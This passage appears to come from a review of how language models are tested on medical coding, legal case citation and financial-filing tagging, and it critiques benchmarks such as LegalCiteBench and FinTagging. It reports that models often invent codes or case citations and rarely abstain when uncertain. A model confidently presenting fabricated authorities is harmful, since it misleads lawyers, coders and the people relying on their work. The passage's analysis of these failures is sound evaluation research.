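Other years also brought many changes. The October 2025 edition added 487 codes and deleted 28, according to AHA Central Office's *What Is in the AHA’s Coding Clinic Fourth Quarter 2025 Release* (2025), and ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists 190 additions and 30 deletions for October 2026. In accounting, the filings in *FinTagging* run from February 2023 to February 2025, and the meaning of InterestExpense changed during that time. The candidate tags in *FinTagging* come from a single edition of the taxonomy, so for the older filings a model may be given a definition that the company did not have when it filed.

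### Leakage

All of these faults can make a model look worse than it is, but leakage makes it look better, because the test documents or their answers were in its training data.

Company filings are public on the SEC's website. In the current format, the tags are hidden in the web page's code, so a training file that keeps the code has each figure next to its tag. Court opinions are also public, and judges normally put a citation right after the sentence it supports. A tester who deletes the citation and asks a model for the missing case may only be testing whether the model remembers the passage.

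Hospital records are less likely to be in training data, since researchers need approval to download MIMIC. However, the 110 outpatient notes are public, and so are the codes Yuan and colleagues published for the collection they come from. Both could have been in Claude Opus 4.8's training data. The model's F1 was 0.48 when it was given no description of the coding style, which suggests it had not memorised the answer key.

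The usual remedy for memorized answers is to test on documents newer than the model's training data. This only partly works, because companies tend to carry forward last year's notes and tags, and judges repeat standard sentences with the same citations. A company that chose the wrong tag in 2024 has probably chosen it again in 2025. If the answer key comes from the 2025 filing, a model that remembers the 2024 filing is marked right for repeating the error, while a model that correctly applies the definitions is marked wrong. Newly listed companies would make a cleaner sample, though a small one.

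### Licences and paid access

Restrictions on the official material limit who can build a test and who can check it. The billing company Medusind's *2026 medical billing and coding updates* refers readers to government tables for the yearly changes to ICD-10-CM, but to the American Medical Association's manual for the complete changes to CPT. Researchers need the association's permission to publish a test that includes CPT's descriptions. SNOMED CT is free to use in the United States and other member countries of SNOMED International, but users must accept a licence that limits redistribution. Searle and colleagues could not release their trained program because it was loaded with UMLS, a large American collection of medical vocabularies that has its own licence.

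The usual workaround is to publish instructions instead of data. Anyone with access to the MIMIC-IV files can rebuild the data for *Characterize Then Distill* with public code. Born and colleagues offer their relabelled SNOMED CT test set only as a patch for people who already hold the original. MIMIC's terms also forbid passing the notes to third parties, so researchers cannot simply paste them into a commercial chatbot.

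In law, the student-run law reviews that publish the Bluebook own its copyright. *The Indigo Book*, which a group at New York University published in 2016, is a free restatement of the Bluebook's citation rules. There are also free collections of court decisions, including a large one from Harvard Law School. But the best-known citators, the indexes that show whether later courts have overruled or criticised a case, belong to Westlaw and Lexis, which charge for access. An outsider can therefore check cheaply that a cited case exists, but may need a subscription to check that it is still good law.

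Restricted material is useful to testers because it is less likely to have leaked into training data. Tests on public filings and opinions are the easiest to rerun, but they are also the most exposed to such leaks.

### Better keys

The standard remedy for a doubtful answer key is to have experts decide the answers. Yuan and colleagues had two experts code each of 207 outpatient notes, with an arbiter for disagreements. When Shing and colleagues audited the resulting codes on 110 of these notes, about 10 per cent still failed. The figure for the set by single coders was 14 per cent, and a difference that small could be due to chance. In accounting, *FinTagging* relied on analysts who checked a sample of the companies' tags. This is less work than choosing tags afresh, but it biases the analysts towards the company's choice.

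Testers can account for changes between editions by stating the document's date and the applicable edition in each question, then scoring the answer against that edition. This works for accounting and medical coding, where old editions remain available, but it doesn't resolve disagreements within one edition.

A tester can also accept more than one answer. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes a Chinese trial of ICD-11 coding in which the examiners allowed alternative codes in some cases, for example where the order of codes within a group did not matter. If two coders have coded each note, a test could require the codes that both chose and permit any that either chose. Suppose that one coder gives A, B and C and the other gives A, B and D. A model that answers A, B and D would get full marks, whereas against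 the first coder alone its precision and recall would both be 67 per cent. However, a generous key may reward a model for adding every borderline code. Shing and colleagues caution that some coding habits, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor called only probable, come close to breaking the rules.

The last option is to leave the key as it is and compare the model with a second human. If J is the overlap between two coders on a note, the F1 of one scored against the other is

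F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 73 per cent gives a score of 0.84. The formula is exact only for a single note, so the average over the 110 notes would be at most 0.84 and probably a little lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 on its own and 0.70 with a matched description of style. It scored only 0.71 even when Shing and colleagues derived the description for each note from the key itself. So disagreement among coders accounts for part of the model's shortfall, but probably not all.

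Human agreement is not a fixed standard, though. The ICD-11 coders' kappa rose from 0.50 to above 0.8 with more training, so a model that looked nearly human against their early work could look clearly worse against their later work. In *RuCCoD*, the experts agreed on only half of the codes, so a model could agree with them as often as they agreed with each other and still be too unreliable to use without review.

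## Tests of memory: codes and case citations without reference material

In a test of memory, the tester gives a model a code's official description, asks for the code and checks the answer against the official list. This avoids some of the problems with answer keys, because the correct answer doesn't depend on a coder's habits. Testing memory is harder in law, where no list specifies which cases answer a legal question, so testers have to find a substitute.

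### Medical codes

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, collected the 27,320 distinct billing codes that the Mount Sinai Health System in New York recorded over 12 months: 7,697 from ICD-9-CM (the older American edition), 15,950 from ICD-10-CM and 3,673 from CPT. In December 2023 they gave each code's description to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 and asked for the code. The newest version of GPT-4 did best, getting 46 per cent of the ICD-9-CM codes, 34 per cent of the ICD-10-CM codes and just under 50 per cent of the CPT codes exactly right. Llama 2 got less than 3 per cent right in each system.

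Most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes. For every 100 ICD-10-CM descriptions, it gave about 34 correct codes, 54 real but wrong codes and 12 invented ones. Deleting the invented codes would have lowered its error rate only from 66 to 61 per cent. On ICD-9-CM, checking that each code exists would have caught just 3 per cent of GPT-4's errors, compared with 46 per cent of Llama 2's. Checking against the codes that insurers accept would have caught somewhat more, because another 13 per cent of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM errors were headings like E11.2.

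The wrong codes were often close to the right ones. About 86 per cent of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes matched the right one for at least three characters in a row, and the errors typically began after the third character, where the code adds details such as the cause or the side of the body. But nearly all the models gave 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, more often than any other wrong CPT code, and Soroush and colleagues could find no pattern in the repeated codes.

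GPT-4 did much better on common codes. Soroush and colleagues drew a second sample of 200 codes from each coding system, giving codes used more often at Mount Sinai a higher chance of selection. The hospital system had used the typical ICD-10-CM code in this sample 1,735 times in the year, compared with 9 times for the typical code in the full set. GPT-4's accuracy on ICD-10-CM was 76 per cent in the sample and 34 per cent in the full set. Because the full set counts every code once, the sample is closer to what a coder would see on an ordinary day, though the difficult cases are often the rare ones.

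Models also did better on short codes and short descriptions. For ICD-10-CM, accuracy correlated more strongly with code length than with code frequency. Soroush and colleagues suggest that common codes appear more often in training data. This fits the proof by Kalai and colleagues that models should make most errors on arbitrary facts they have rarely seen.

### Newer models

*Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications* (Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) reports a similar test of eight open models. The best, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave the right code for 32 per cent of the 12,542 entries in the World Health Organization's ICD-10. GPT-4 scored about the same in 2023, although the WHO's codes are shorter and less detailed than the American ones. On ICD-11, which countries have only recently begun to use, the same Llama model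 got 91 of 30,966 codes right. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine, reached only 7 per cent on ICD-10.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models' scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5 72B's score on ICD-10 from 3 to 18 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 32 to 31. A single prompt can therefore understate what a model has stored. Testing in only one direction can do the same. When Lunardi and colleagues gave Llama the codes and asked for the descriptions, it reproduced 2,131 descriptions word for word, but it had failed to produce the code from the description for 1,189 of those.

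Lunardi and colleagues also report that a code's frequency in real use only weakly predicts success, which seems to conflict with the Mount Sinai results. Both could be true, because the Mount Sinai results compare codes in constant use with a full list of mostly rare codes, and frequency may predict little among the rare ones.

In a side test for *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) joined the official descriptions of one to five ICD-10-CM codes into a text and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the codes. Its F1 was 0.44 when they drew the codes from the whole list and 0.81 when they drew them from codes that occur in MIMIC-IV. The most comparable earlier result to the 0.81 is GPT-4's 34 per cent on the codes that Mount Sinai used in a year. This suggests a large improvement on codes that hospitals use, though the MIMIC-IV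 set probably contains fewer rare codes and F1 on several codes at once is a slightly different measure.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the low score to codes that are nearly right, such as M54.50 when the key has M54.5. But M54.50 is one of the codes that replaced M54.5 in 2021, so the model gave the current code and the key has the old one. If the key contains many such codes, the score of 0.44 is too low.

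Models can learn nearly the whole list of codes if developers train them on it, although a memorised list goes out of date every October. In *Memorize and Rank* (2025), GPT-4 recalled 45 per cent of ICD-9 codes from their definitions, almost the same as its score in the Mount Sinai study. Models with 7 billion parameters recalled nearly all the codes after training on the code list, and GPT-2 large, a far smaller model from 2019, recalled 80 per cent. Poor recall is more likely to come from the usual training data, which contains many descriptions of diseases but few of their codes, than from a limit on what models can store.

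These tests rarely check whether a model can recognise a fake code. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, mixed altered ICD codes with real ones and told eight models to name the diagnoses for the real ones only. Seven of the models never skipped a fake code, and GPT-4 skipped 36 per cent of them. The test was probably tiny, since GPT-4's score is exactly 4 out of 11. It may also have been faulty, because the paper's sample question treats A12.01 as a real code, but ICD-10 has no category A12. A model that refused to name it would have been right.

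None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Case citations: LegalCiteBench

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) built *LegalCiteBench* from 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade, using the judges' citations as the answer key. Three language models summarised each opinion and turned the summary into questions worded as a practising lawyer would ask them. Chen and colleagues gave the resulting 23,646 questions, divided into five tasks, to 21 models that had no access to search or documents.

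| Task | Questions | What the model has to do | Range of scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | 4,899 | List the cases the judge cited, given a client's problem | 0.1 to 6.8 |
| Citation completion | 4,899 | List the judge's remaining cases, given two to four of them | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Error detection | 5,474 | Decide whether a citation is correct, and correct it if not | 41 to 76 |
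| Case matching | 1,997 | Name the case behind an anonymised set of facts | 35 to 74 |
| Case verification | 6,377 | Decide whether a named case is the right authority, and name the right one if not | 67 to 96 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on both retrieval and completion, but no model exceeded 7 on either. Size helped a little. Llama 3.1 scored 1.5 on retrieval with 8 billion parameters and 3.8 with 70 billion. Training on legal text did not help much with recall. SaulLM-54B, a legal model, scored highest on error detection, at 76, but scored about 4 on retrieval and completion. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are much better at checking a citation than at producing one.

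They also measure how models fail. Their Misleading Answer Rate covers retrieval, completion and case matching, and counts only answers that score 40 or less:

Misleading Answer Rate = low-scoring answers that name a specific case or citation / all low-scoring answers

When models failed, they nearly always named a case anyway. The rate was above 94 per cent for 20 of 21 models, and 89 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

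The rate ignores how often a model is right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and names a wrong case for the other 10 has a rate of 100 per cent, while one that gets nothing right, names a wrong case 60 times and abstains 40 times has a rate of 60 per cent. An answer can also score low when most of its cases are correct. If the judge cited 30 cases and the model lists 10, of which 7 are on the judge's list, the answer's F1 is 2 × 7 / (10 + 30) = 0.35, or 35 points, and it counts as misleading.

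The original instructions told models to list the relevant cases directly. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues added an instruction telling models not to guess if they were uncertain of the exact legal citation, but to report that they could not verify it. They tested three open models on all 9,798 retrieval and completion questions. The Misleading Answer Rate fell from 100 to 63 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 90 to 70 for Qwen3 14B, and only from 100 to 98 for Mistral 7B.

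Accuracy was close to zero with and without the instruction not to guess. Abstaining was therefore the right choice on nearly every question, but even Llama, which responded most to the instruction, abstained on only 37 per cent. A model that knows half the answers might withhold some of them when told not to guess, but this experiment couldn't test that because these models got almost no answers right.

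### Problems with the scores

The gap between checking and producing citations is smaller than it appears in the table, because the tasks are scored differently. On retrieval and completion, an answer with none of the judge's cases scores 0. On the other three tasks, a language model grades each answer from 0 to 5, and many wrong answers get 2 points, or 40 out of 100.

In case matching, a model earns 2 points for naming the wrong case. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, about what they would get by naming the wrong case nearly every time. In error detection, a model earns 2 points for claiming an error where there is none, and 2 for spotting a real error without correcting it. A model that objected to every citation and never supplied the right one would score 40, and sixteen of the models scored between 41 and 48.

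Approving every citation scores higher than rejecting every citation. It earns 5 points when the citation is right and 1 when it is wrong, for a total of 60 out of 100 if half the citations are right. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, scored 58 and 59, which may reflect a bias towards approval and very little knowledge of citations.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored 91 on case verification, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. Bias alone is a less convincing explanation here. Approving every case would score 91 only if the named case were right in almost nine questions out of ten, and Chen and colleagues built the wrong versions by swapping the case in the right ones, which suggests a more even split. A model may be able to score well from the wording of the questions alone. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, a lawyer describes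 what the Utah Supreme Court held in the *Womack* estate case and then asks whether to cite a Kansas hospital case for that principle, so the first line of the question already names the right case. If the other questions follow the same pattern, a program that compared the two names would get a perfect score without knowing any law.

The scoring for retrieval and completion errs the other way, by marking some valid answers wrong. A real case that supports the lawyer's point counts as wrong if the judge didn't cite it, as *Griggs* would if the judge had cited only *Bowles*. Judges also cite cases on procedural points that a question of 60 to 100 words may not mention. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unlisted citations into four groups: untraceable, garbled, real but irrelevant, and real and possibly relevant. They don't publish figures for these groups, so the share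 of "misleading" answers that contained invented cases is unknown.

Models also lose points when they give a parallel citation, because the grader matches text. One judge's list includes 135 S. Ct. 1609, and a model that gave the same case as 575 U.S. 348 would get no credit.

Chen and colleagues also limited most answers to 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves room for perhaps 15 full citations. If the judge cited 30 cases, a perfect model could list only half of them but would still score 67, so the limit doesn't generally explain scores below 7. It may explain some of the lowest ones, since a model that reasons at length before answering can run out of space. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained to reason this way, scored 0.06 on retrieval.

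The grader is another source of doubt. GPT-4o-mini graded the main test, but it also helped to write the questions and was one of the 21 models tested. Qwen3-32B graded the abstention experiment, where Qwen3 14B scored 0.1 out of 100 on retrieval and completion with the original prompt, compared with 2.5 and 6.3 when GPT-4o-mini was the grader. Part of the difference may be because the abstention experiment counted any grade the program could not read as a wrong answer.

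Even so, the models do poorly on retrieval and completion. If the true scores were five times higher, the best would still be only about 34. But the test shows that models cannot reproduce a particular judge's list, which is different from inventing cases.

### Drafting legal documents

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured more directly how often models invent citations. The Princeton researchers collected court filings in which AI had fabricated citations, and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. In one prompt, the user requests an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman should have to pay court fees, describes her finances and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023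 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They checked all of the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the volume and page belonged to different cases. One model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A look-up that checks only whether 995 F.2d 348 exists would pass this citation, so the checker has to compare the name too.

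The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 per cent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues found that the difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

The average document had about 11 citations, so a rate of 1.23 per cent means about one bad citation in every seven documents, and 6.57 per cent means about seven bad citations in every ten documents. The true gap is probably wider, because newer models put more citations in each document.

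The reason for the rise is unclear. Liu and colleagues note that newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one of the GPT-4o models. Obscure cases are harder for a reader to verify, and a model probably remembers them less well. But the GPT-4o family cited the least famous cases and also had the lowest rates, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

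The prompts may cover far fewer than 92 distinct legal problems, since two of the printed examples concern the same woman and the same kind of objection with different facts. They also come from filings in which AI had already made errors, so they may overrepresent topics on which the models of the time were weak. That would exaggerate the early rates and some of the improvement since.

The rates of 1 to 7 per cent can be consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that models nearly always fail, because the tasks are very different. In a drafting task, a model can choose any cases it remembers well, whereas in retrieval it has to find the particular cases that one judge chose. Suppose a model lists 10 real cases, correctly cited, and 2 of them are among the 20 cited in a judge's opinion. By the Princeton definition, none of the model's citations is hallucinated. In LegalCiteBench its F1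 is 2 × 2 / (10 + 20) = 0.13, or 13 points, which is twice the best score of any model in the test.

Neither figure measures the share of citations a lawyer could safely use. LegalCiteBench rejects many that would be fine, and the Princeton count accepts any real case with the right name, even if it doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Liu and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound for this reason. The fall from 25 per cent to single figures was in errors that a database search can expose. The experiment did not measure whether errors that can be found only by reading the opinion also fell.

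### Memory and tools

Many professional systems search a database or code list before they answer, so the model doesn't need to have memorised it. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, a search engine found candidate codes for 437 Brazilian clinical phrases, and 33 models picked a code for each from a classification used in family medicine. Twenty-eight of them had an F1 above 0.8. A model's score on a memory test would be a poor guide to its performance in such a system, where the search has to find the right entry and the model has to recognise it.

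Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that coding can be hard even with access to the official list, which Lunardi and colleagues withheld because they thought it would make their task "largely trivial". Cohen and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 with an index of official descriptions, and its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.70 on the full ICD-10-CM list and from 0.81 to 0.93 on the MIMIC-IV codes. It still fell 30 points short of a perfect score on the full list, even though the text it had to code consisted only of official descriptions, each of which in principle had an exact match in the index.

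Giving a model the official list can also reduce errors without increasing the number of cases it codes correctly. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* tested GPT-5 on German procedure codes for brain tumour operations. With the official catalogue in the prompt, GPT-5 invented fewer codes and made fewer mistakes in total, but the number of correctly coded cases did not change significantly. That number rose only when the researchers added detailed coding rules or sample phrases.

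Memory still matters for models with tools, because a model may fall back on it when it fails to use them or when a search returns nothing. The tests show the kinds of errors that are likely in those cases. More than half of GPT-4's answers on ICD-10-CM were real codes with the wrong meaning, so checking only that the code exists would not catch them. A model that almost never abstains when asked for a citation may also fail to search when it should, though none of these experiments gave models a search tool and recorded when they used it.

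## Tests of tagging figures in company filings

An accountant tagging a filing reads a figure and decides which concept it reports, and seldom has to recall a tag from its official description. To test a model on this task, researchers take filings that companies have already tagged, remove the tags and compare the model's choices with the companies'. Early tests used a list of 139 common tags, and trained models did well. The best model of GPT-4o's generation picked the right concept for about one figure in five when it had to choose from the whole US GAAP taxonomy.

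### From 139 tags to the whole taxonomy

FiNER-139, from 2022, contains 1.1 million sentences from SEC filings, with labels for 139 of the most common tags. The tests used BERT, a small language model that labels words instead of writing text. Ordinary BERT breaks a number such as 12,028 into fragments and may give each fragment a different label. According to the history in *FinTagging*, replacing each number with a single marker largely solved this, and a version of BERT pretrained on SEC filings reached an F1 of 0.82.

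FNXL, from 2023, raised the number of tags to 2,794. According to *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it contains 142,922 figures in 79,088 sentences from 2,339 companies. Most of the tags are rare, so the score depends heavily on the method of averaging. Micro-F1 pools all the figures, while macro-F1 averages the separate scores for each tag, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one. If 900 of 1,000 figures belong to 10 common tags and the other 100 each have a rare tag of their own, a model that gets only the common tags right is correct on 90 per cent of the figures, but its macro-F1 is about 0.09. On FNXL, the FiNER method had a micro-F1 of 0.76, and a method designed for very long lists of labels had the better macro-F1, 0.48.

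A test with a short list of common tags misses many of the hardest confusions because it leaves out most of the similar tags. The taxonomy has separate concepts for current restricted cash (cash that a company may not freely spend), noncurrent restricted cash, and a company's total cash including the restricted part. If only one of these is on the list, a model can pick it from the word "restricted" without noticing whether the sentence says "current" or "non-current". FiNER-139 includes some close pairs, such as InterestExpense and InterestExpenseDebt, but the 30 annual reports in the first version of *FinTagging* used 2,288 different concepts, about 16 times as many as FiNER-139.

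FiNER-139 and FNXL also leave out tables, which hold about nine in ten of the figures in *FinTagging*. A figure in a sentence usually has its explanation beside it, but the meaning of a table cell depends on the row label, the column heading, the table's title and sometimes a note on another page.

### FinTagging

*FinTagging* covers 142 annual reports with 261,457 tagged figures, and the model has to choose among 17,388 concepts from the 2024 edition of the taxonomy. When experts audited a sample of the answer key, their raw agreement was 96 per cent and their kappa was 0.81. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which was about 79 per cent here because most tags received the same verdict. *FinTagging* leaves out custom tags, which made up about 15 per cent of the tagged facts in the 30 reports of its first version. *Herculean* (2026), a test of auditing skills that builds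 on the work of Wang and colleagues, avoids the problem of changing definitions by pairing each filing with the edition of the taxonomy that the company used.

The team split the task into two steps. In the finding step, the model reads a sentence or a table and lists every financial figure with its type, which can be money, a percentage, a number of shares, an amount per share or a count. It must ignore dates and phone numbers, and an answer counts only if both the value and the type are right. In the linking step, the model receives one figure, its type and the sentence or table row around it. A search supplies 200 candidate concepts, and the model chooses one.

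The best F1 for finding figures was 0.69, and the best accuracy for linking them to concepts was 0.19. The smaller first version of the test gave similar results, 0.72 and 0.17, both from DeepSeek-V3. The models could therefore usually tell that a number was an amount of money, for example, but seldom which of the many monetary concepts it belonged to.

In the first version, the team also trained the BERT model from the FiNER work on ten more annual reports. Its micro-F1 for the whole task was 0.21, against 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 did better on macro-F1, which gives rare tags more weight, scoring 0.06 against 0.03. The same kind of BERT model had scored 0.82 on FiNER-139. Part of the drop comes from the much smaller training set, but part must come from the tables and the thousands of extra tags.

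The team also ran a closed-book version in which the model had to do the whole task in one step. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small finance model all scored zero. The team concludes that making language models choose among thousands of labels in one step is not a valid way to evaluate them.

A score of zero probably understates what the models know. Nearly every balance sheet has a line for total assets, which companies tag Assets, and a model that could tag only that line would score above zero. The set-up may partly explain the score. One of the two example tags in the prompt, AssetsCurrentAbstract, is a heading that can't carry a figure. In the first version, the team also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, although the longest correct answer in the finding step alone was 5,465 tokens long.

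### Is the search or the choice at fault?

For linking, a program converts each official concept and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and returns the 200 concepts closest to the question. The right concept was among them for 33 per cent of figures overall, 65 per cent of those in sentences and 30 per cent of those in tables. When the team searched with the 50 characters on either side of a table figure instead of its whole row, the rate fell below 1 per cent, probably because those characters are often more numbers.

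Linking accuracy can't exceed this 33 per cent. Out of 100 figures, the right concept is on the list for 33. The best model picks it for 19 of those, or 58 per cent, and picks another concept from the list for the other 14. For the remaining 67 figures, every candidate is wrong, but the prompt requires one tag and doesn't offer "none of these" as an answer. On this reading, most of the errors come from the search, and the design of the test makes the model give a wrong tag instead of reporting that no candidate fits.

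Another experiment suggests the opposite. Accuracy was only 21 per cent when the team included the correct concept among the candidates. These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the model still got the same 19 right, it must have gained only two or three of the other 67, where the search had failed. That is a success rate of about 4 per cent, compared with 58 per cent where the search had worked.

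One possible explanation is that the search and the model fail on the same figures because both work from a single sentence or row. In the first version, a linking question averaged 61 tokens, while a whole table averaged about 1,000. If a row is labelled only "Other, net", the search has little to look for and the model has little basis for recognising the right concept when it appears. The two experiments may also have used different samples or lists of candidates. *FinTagging* doesn't explain how the team supplied the correct concepts, so it is unclear whether a perfect search would raise accuracy above half or hardly at all.

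Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, provide some evidence that the main difficulty is working out what a figure represents. With a different search method, the right concept was among the top 200 results for 75 per cent of figures but among the top 10 for only 24 per cent. When they searched with the concept's official label and definition, the right concept was always in the top 10 and came first 96 per cent of the time. The search can therefore find a concept that is described properly. Describing it is hard because the average table in their data contains 21 figures, so the text around any one cell also describes the concepts of its neighbours.

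### Which tags models confuse

Ye and colleagues give the most detailed descriptions of confused tags. They had a language model study another model's errors on FiNER questions and write rules to prevent them. The table lists some of those confusions and one from *FinTagging*. Neither source counts how often each kind of confusion occurs.

| Tags | What separates them | What misleads the model |
|---|---|---|
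| InterestExpense; InterestExpenseDebt | All interest, or only interest on debt | The printed line may be the same |
| DebtInstrumentFaceAmount; DebtInstrumentCarryingAmount; DebtInstrumentFairValue | The principal, the value in the accounts, or the market value | All are dollar amounts for the same notes |
| DebtInstrumentFaceAmount; LineOfCreditFacilityMaximumBorrowingCapacity | A fixed loan, or the most that a company may borrow | The word "facility" |
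| DebtInstrumentCarryingAmount; LineOfCreditFacilityCurrentBorrowingCapacity | What the company owes, or what it may borrow at present | The word "outstanding" |
| DebtInstrumentInterestRateStatedPercentage; DebtInstrumentBasisSpreadOnVariableRate1 | The full interest rate, or the margin added to a benchmark rate | Both are percentages for the same loan |
| RestrictedCashAndCashEquivalentsNoncurrent; CashCashEquivalentsRestrictedCashAndRestrictedCashEquivalents | Restricted cash held for the long term, or all cash | Both names mention restricted cash |

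A single paragraph of a filing can give three values for the same debt. Suppose a company issues notes with a face amount of $100 million but sells them at a discount for $98 million. The carrying amount starts at $98 million and rises towards $100 million as the company writes off the discount. If interest rates then go up, the fair value, which is what investors would pay for the notes, may fall to $95 million. An automatic check of data and period types would accept any of the three, but an analyst who wants to know how much the company must repay needs the face amount.

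A model can understand a filing and still choose a tag that differs from the answer key. In the *FinTagging* case, a company reports restricted cash of $31 million in other current assets and $121 million in other non-current assets. The company tagged the $31 million as RestrictedCashAndCashEquivalentsAtCarryingValue, while DeepSeek-V3 chose RestrictedCashAndCashEquivalentsCurrent. The team explains the mismatch by saying that the paragraph describes restricted cash as a whole. But the sentence places the $31 million in current assets, and the official definition of the company's concept covers restricted cash classified as current. The model seems to have understood the sentence and only chosen the wrong concept name.

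DeepSeek-V3 made a real error in tagging the $121 million. The right concept, RestrictedCashAndCashEquivalentsNoncurrent, was second on the list of 200 candidates, but the model chose the concept for all of a company's cash. The team calls the chosen concept a narrower variant of the right one, though it is much broader. Software that read the tag would report $121 million as the company's entire cash.

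### Methods for telling similar tags apart

Hu and colleagues try to separate similar tags by comparing their descriptions instead of their names. A model trained on tagged filings reads the sentence containing a figure and describes the concept the figure seems to report. A search then finds the ten official descriptions closest to the model's description. A program shuffles these ten, splits them into two groups of five and has GPT-3.5 choose the closest match in each group. After eight rounds, the method selects the description with the most votes.

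On the public part of FNXL, this raised the share of figures with the right tag to 86.2 per cent, from 83.5 per cent for the best earlier method. Macro-F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.51, but a different earlier method had already reached 0.48, so the gain over the best previous result was about 3 points. A macro-F1 of 0.51 means that the system still does badly on many rare tags.

In this system, GPT-3.5 receives only the first model's description of the concept, not the company's sentence. If the first model mistakenly describes a "Tranche A loan facility" as a credit line, GPT-3.5 will look for the official description closest to a credit line. The voting can correct errors in GPT-3.5's search, but not the first model's misreading of the sentence.

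Ma and colleagues address this by having a model write several partial descriptions of a figure, based on different readings of it. Each description has fields for things like the type of event, the scope and the period. The model leaves a field blank when the table doesn't give enough information to fill it, because a wrong guess would steer the search to the wrong part of the taxonomy, while a blank does little harm. The program searches with each description and merges the results, and a model then checks the candidates field by field. This put the right concept first for 18.5 per cent of figures, compared with 4.1 per cent for a search on the raw cell and its context. That is a large gain, but still far below the 96 per cent for searches with the official wording.

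Another approach is to train the model on the tags. FinLoRA's *Financial Data Reporting*, the documentation for an open set of finance tests and training recipes, describes two versions of the FiNER task. In one, the model sees a sentence and a figure but no list of tags. According to the documentation, which gives no scores, untrained models do poorly because they don't know which tags are valid, and models trained on tagged examples do well. In the other, the prompt includes the permitted tags and usually four questions at once to save space. The average prompt with the FNXL tags is nearly four times as long as the one with FiNER's 139, and listing every concept in the taxonomy would make the prompt much longer still. A list also gives the model only the valid names, not the rules for choosing between, for example, InterestExpense and InterestExpenseDebt. Some systems, such as XBRL-Agent,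 give the model a search tool and a calculator.

Notes in the prompt can supply the missing explanations. Ye and colleagues had a model attempt 200 FiNER questions and an AI agent write notes based on its mistakes, then repeated the process over several rounds. The final notes raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on 100 new questions from 58 to 75 per cent, while solved examples without notes raised it only to 64 per cent. The notes also helped models that had no part in writing them, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which went from 17 to 65 per cent. The best rival method for writing notes reached 71 per cent with DeepSeek, and the four-answer difference could easily be chance.

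The 100 questions covered only 12 tags, all about debt and credit. Neither InterestExpense nor InterestExpenseDebt is among them, so the experiment can't show whether notes help with the pair that Ye and colleagues use to illustrate the difficulty. Some of the rules also seem to fit the answer key better than the taxonomy. One assigns LongTermDebtFairValue to the fair value of a particular set of notes as well as to that of long-term debt in general. This works here because DebtInstrumentFairValue, the tag for a single debt, is not one of the 12 answers. Another assigns the amount outstanding under a revolving credit facility to DebtInstrumentCarryingAmount, although LineOfCredit, which is one of the 12, is defined for amounts drawn on a line of credit. Companies may well have tagged the training examples this way. A model that follows these rules will match the companies' tags more often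 but won't necessarily apply the definitions better.

Notes work best when they are specific. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a model to learn notes from 500 FiNER questions. Revising the notes after every question produced 246 notes and an accuracy of 76 per cent. Revising them only after large batches left 11 mostly general reminders and an accuracy of 71 per cent. Merging the lessons in small groups brought accuracy back to 77 per cent in much less time. Even specific notes are not always useful. The model marks each note as helpful or harmful as it works, and one on InterestExpenseDebt had four harmful marks and three helpful ones.

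### Models from 2026

In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 2025 annual reports of 90 European companies. The reports are in English, French and Greek, and the companies tagged them with the IFRS taxonomy. In one task, the model sees passages or tables from three companies, one in each language. Every figure for one concept is marked, and the model picks that concept from four options. Eight of the 15 models scored between 97.3 and 99.4 per cent.

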